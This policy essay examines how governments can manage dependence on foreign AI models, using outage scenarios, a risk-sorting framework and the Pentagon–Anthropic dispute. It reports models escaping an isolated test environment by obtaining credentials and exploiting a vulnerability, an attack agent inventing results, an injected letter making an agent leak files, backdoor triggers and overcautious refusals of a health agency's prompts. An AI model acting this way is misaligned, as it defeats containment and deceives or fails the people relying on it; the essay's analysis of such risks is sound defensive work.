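American agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on answers taken from American models, another input that American companies may cut off. The Decoder suggests that such training may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on exploits than expected from its general ability. If the accusation is right and American companies learn to prevent the practice, Chinese models could fall further behind. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the Chinese models' progress depends on it.

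Beijing could stop exports itself. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China might restrict future models if, for example, somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. A country relying on Chinese weights as a fallback from American models would then lose its source of new ones. American efforts to keep Chinese weights out of the market also face well-funded opposition. On 24 July a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, but that interest also makes them likely to keep lobbying.

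If the supply of new models ended tomorrow, a stored model that is six months behind the frontier today would be 18 months behind in a year, which matters a great deal if attackers have newer models. Saving the current models is still a cheap precaution. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government can archive every important release and decide later which ones to allocate chips to.

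### A thousand alerts a day

Some arithmetic shows how much a weaker model might be worth. Suppose a government security team receives 1,000 alerts a day and clears them all with the help of a hosted model, but can clear only 300 without it. The model then becomes unavailable for 18 days, as Fable did in June 2026, with no older version to replace it.

With no fallback, 700 alerts go unread each day and the backlog reaches 12,600. If a reserve model handles half of those alerts, 350 go unread each day and the backlog reaches 6,300. If the team can handle 1,400 alerts a day once the hosted model returns, it would need 32 days to clear the backlog without the fallback and 16 days with it, while also handling new alerts.

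These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Backlog after the outage |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 12,600 |
| Reserve clears half the remainder | 6,300 |
| Same, but it takes five days to start | 8,050 |
| Same, but checking its work cuts what staff can clear to 200 a day | 7,200 |
| Reserve clears 90 per cent of the remainder | 1,260 |
| Alerts rise to 1,500 a day and the reserve can still clear only 350 | 15,300 |
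| Reserve clears half, but the outage lasts 90 days | 31,500 |

Starting the reserve five days late adds 1,750 alerts to the backlog, which is more than the entire backlog when a very good reserve starts immediately. For an outage of a given length, a surge in alerts does the most damage, because a reserve with a fixed number of chips cannot grow to meet it. Attackers may well cause such a surge if they know a country's defenders have just lost their best tool.

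The size of the backlog is also a crude measure of harm, since most alerts are false alarms. A modest model that ranks alerts well can protect a network better than one that closes many of them. Suppose 50 of each day's 1,000 alerts are serious. If staff read 300 in no particular order, they catch about 15 of the serious ones and miss 35, or 630 over the 18 days. A reserve model that correctly handles half the remainder, also in no particular order, cuts that to about 315. If the reserve instead clears nothing but ranks the alerts so that 45 of the 50 serious ones are among the 300 that staff read, the backlog is still 12,600, but the team misses only 90 serious alerts over the same period.

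If the reserve model can close alerts, it may also dismiss real attacks. In the original example, it handles 6,300 alerts, of which about 315 are serious. If it wrongly closes a tenth of those, about 32 real attacks will leave the queue, and nobody will review them when the hosted model is available again. The team can estimate this error rate in advance by running the reserve model on last month's alerts and comparing its decisions with the known outcomes.

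## Which government functions can bear the risk?

Governments have to sort their functions by how much harm losing a foreign AI model would do, because no single rule suits them all. A security team that loses its model for 18 days may miss attacks that do lasting damage, while a correspondence unit would have to write its own letters. A ban on foreign models would deprive the correspondence unit of a useful tool and protect little, but a rule relaxed enough for routine letters would be reckless for the security team. Telecom policy shows how difficult this sorting can be.

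### Why a line inside a network is hard to hold

In 2020, Britain tried to keep Huawei out of the core of its mobile networks, which depended on the core staying separate from the rest of the network. Australian officials expected 5G to end that separation. In older networks, specialised machines in a few buildings did the sensitive work, but 5G does much of it in software, which operators can run on ordinary computers near the masts to reduce delays. British officials believed operators could still keep the sensitive functions separate, but even if they could, someone would have to check the separation whenever an operator reorganised its network.

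Sorting AI by department would cause similar trouble, especially with agents, which are models that can use other software. A chatbot sees only what an official pastes into it. If a tax office gives its correspondence unit an agent, the agent has to read a taxpayer's file to explain why a bill went up, and the office may also let it send the reply to save time. The office may still list the agent as a tool for drafting letters, even though it now reads text written by strangers, opens confidential records and sends messages outside the office. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an instruction hidden in one person's letter could make the agent send out another person's file.

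Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems from a test environment that OpenAI believed it had isolated. The models had obtained credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability. Any organisation can practise containment on its own machines, even if it owns no frontier model.

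It is therefore safer to classify an AI system by what it can access than by which office uses it. An agent that can open tax records needs the same protection as the tax records. The office can lower the risk by removing permissions, such as letting the agent draft replies but not send them. As with the British line, someone has to review the classification whenever the office adds a connection. But a list of permissions is probably easier to check than the layout of a telephone network.

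### Four questions

A ministry can sort its uses of AI by asking how long each function can do without the model, how sensitive the data are, how much the model's outputs influence decisions, and how long it would take to replace the model. It can then judge how much damage denial of access, disclosure of data or tampering with the model could do, and how much preparation each function needs. If replacing the model would take longer than the function can do without it, a backup has to cover the gap.

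Officials will find it hardest to judge how much a model influences decisions. A human usually has the formal authority to decide, but someone who approves 60 recommendations an hour exercises little judgment. A ministry can test how closely staff review recommendations by adding deliberate mistakes to some of them. If staff approve most of the flawed ones, the ministry should treat the model as the decision-maker.

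The answers below are rough judgements for four common functions, and a ministry should replace them with its own measurements.

| Function | Tolerable outage | Data | Influence on decisions | Time to replace | Policy that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Weeks | Mostly routine | Low, if an official edits each letter | Days or weeks | Rely on allied suppliers |
| Deciding benefit claims | Days | Health, income and family records | High | Months | National control of a tested model |
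| Defending networks | Hours | Logs and lists of unrepaired flaws | High, if the model can dismiss alerts | Weeks, with no equal for the hardest work | Allied frontier models, with a national reserve |
| Analysing intelligence | Hours to weeks | Secret, including the questions | High and hard to check | Six months or more | National control on isolated machines |

Losing an AI assistant that drafts routine letters would be a modest problem. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If those reports were accurate, an outage would lose them about 8,700 hours a day in total, but no service would have to stop. Even that figure may be too high, since a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that Copilot made staff more productive. The ordinary service of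 a company in an allied country is good enough for this work, and a full inspection would not be worth the expense. Letters about medical records or negotiations with other governments belong in a more protected system.

**Benefit claims.** A late payment can leave a family without food, and a wrong decision can do so for months. An ordinary program can calculate the payment once staff have established the facts, so the office does not need the most capable model, but it does need a stable one. If a provider changes its model in March, two people with identical circumstances may get different answers in February and April. An open-weight model on government machines avoids this because the office decides when to change versions. Before each change, inspectors can run the new version on last year's claims and check whether altering only a claimant's nationality or address changes the result.

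In benefits decisions, ordinary error is a more likely danger than foreign tampering, and national control does not make the decisions fair. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, using a crude formula that averaged their annual income over the year. No foreign supplier caused the error. Officials need to be able to explain and reverse a decision regardless of who made the model.

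The case for using a foreign frontier model is strongest in network defence, because attackers use these models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though it succeeded against only a few targets and invented some of its results. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite tests by Britain's NCSC on a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65.

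Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, says that since the June order other countries must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models a step behind the best. A security team can use both kinds for different tasks. It can look for software flaws with a frontier model from an allied country, since that work can be interrupted, and give the model a copy of the code kept off the live network. Sorting alerts cannot wait, so the team can do that with an open-weight model on its own machines. The open-weight model should come from a developer the government trusts, because a hidden trigger could make it ignore a particular attacker.

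The risk of disclosure still limits what the team should send abroad. A list of unrepaired flaws in a country's power stations would be valuable to any intelligence service, including a friendly one. Sending widely used open-source code is less risky, because the provider state can examine that code anyway.

**Intelligence.** An analyst's questions can be as secret as the files, since they show what a government suspects. A provider's ordinary service is unsuitable because the provider could see those questions. Installing the model on an isolated network solves most of this problem and protects against a sudden cut-off, but the model could still produce slanted summaries. Analysts would have trouble noticing, because they use summaries to avoid reading every document. They can compare summaries from different developers' models and check a sample against the original documents. A government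 should also exclude developers from states it spies on, because those states have the most to gain from slanted summaries. For most countries, the best model that meets these conditions will be either a closed model licensed from a developer in an allied country or an open-weight model.

### What governments use now

Britain's recent purchases broadly fit this sorting. In 2025, its Humphrey tools for civil servants used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For more sensitive work, the Ministry of Defence bought an isolated Google cloud that year for £400 million, and NATO's communications agency ordered one too. France's armed forces ministry made a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company, that lets the forces run its models on French infrastructure. These choices protect secrets fairly well, but Britain and NATO still depend on an American company for new versions.

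The best-documented military deployment is in the United States, because a lawsuit made the details public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

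Once Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. One safeguard scores each prompt for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving it. This is close to the isolated arrangement that a cautious state would want if it depended on a foreign provider.

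Civilian agencies can get less suitable model versions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A health ministry abroad could run into the same refusals during an outbreak, so it should test a commercial model on its own questions before relying on it.

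### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control, but only the contract enforced these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected that at one meeting Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the military called the company for authorisation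 in real time.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that needed a transition, like the Pentagon, up to six months. Hegseth also told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. On its face, that order covered European arms companies that sell to the Pentagon.

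The order showed that some uses are much easier to switch off than others. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September its technology chief said that 90 per cent of the classified workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish by October.

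More than six months is a useful but imperfect benchmark for replacing a model in classified work. A court injunction suspended part of the pressure to switch from late March, which may have slowed the Pentagon, although it remained free to change suppliers. Other customers could take longer, because few have as much money or as many domestic alternatives, and the Pentagon's old model kept working throughout. The civilian figures measure only how fast agencies removed Claude. The health department told staff to look for alternatives after it had decided to disable the model, so some offices may have had no replacement ready.

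### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
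| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Court set it aside | It remains in force |

The California judge found that the government had violated the constitution's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. The Pentagon's conduct also undermined its claim of danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, writing "we are very close here".

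The Washington court found Anthropic's motives irrelevant under the broader law, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security work. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

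The majority has a good argument on the technical point. An isolated copy protects a customer from a cut-off today, but the supplier still decides what the next version will do. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related claim that a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, was writing about an American company and its own government. A foreign ministry has the same problem and much less leverage. But this argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call the first one a security threat, and every other closed model carries the same risk.

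Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case with all its judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and no decision is known as of early December. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

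For about two years, Anthropic's terms limited what the world's most powerful military could do with Claude on its own systems. When the Pentagon objected, it could threaten Anthropic's business and turn to other American suppliers. Denmark or New Zealand could do neither, so they should compare a provider's terms with their plans before they build anything. They should also check whom the terms protect, because Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but that ban would not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to watch Danes.

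Future American contracts may contain fewer such limits. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the government has proposed terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it sees fit. These terms were still a proposal in late June 2026.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) applies some of these lessons to American security agencies. It criticises earlier administrations for depending on single vendors and tells agencies to use diverse suppliers. Agencies have 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the US government as a customer of technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

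The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies.

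A contract clause protects less than an isolated copy of the model, because a company that breaks its promise can still interrupt the work. American agencies can at least expect their own courts and government to enforce the clause. A dependent state that copied the rule would have to add foreign governments to the list of those who must not be able to disable the system. No frontier model on a provider's ordinary service would then meet that requirement, so the rule would suit intelligence work but not tasks like drafting letters.

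The rule on diverse suppliers also protects the Pentagon better than it would protect a Danish ministry. If all the ministry's suppliers were American, it would still be exposed to an order from the US government.

Even the US government has found its own rule hard to follow. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that federal agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos but had no clear guidance on whether they could use it. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was already using the model, and the memorandum allows a waiver for such cases. A waiver can last up to a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. Other governments could allow similar waivers when a security team needs a model that their rules would exclude. Each waiver would have a named official responsible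 for it and a date by which the team must find a replacement or justify the exception again.
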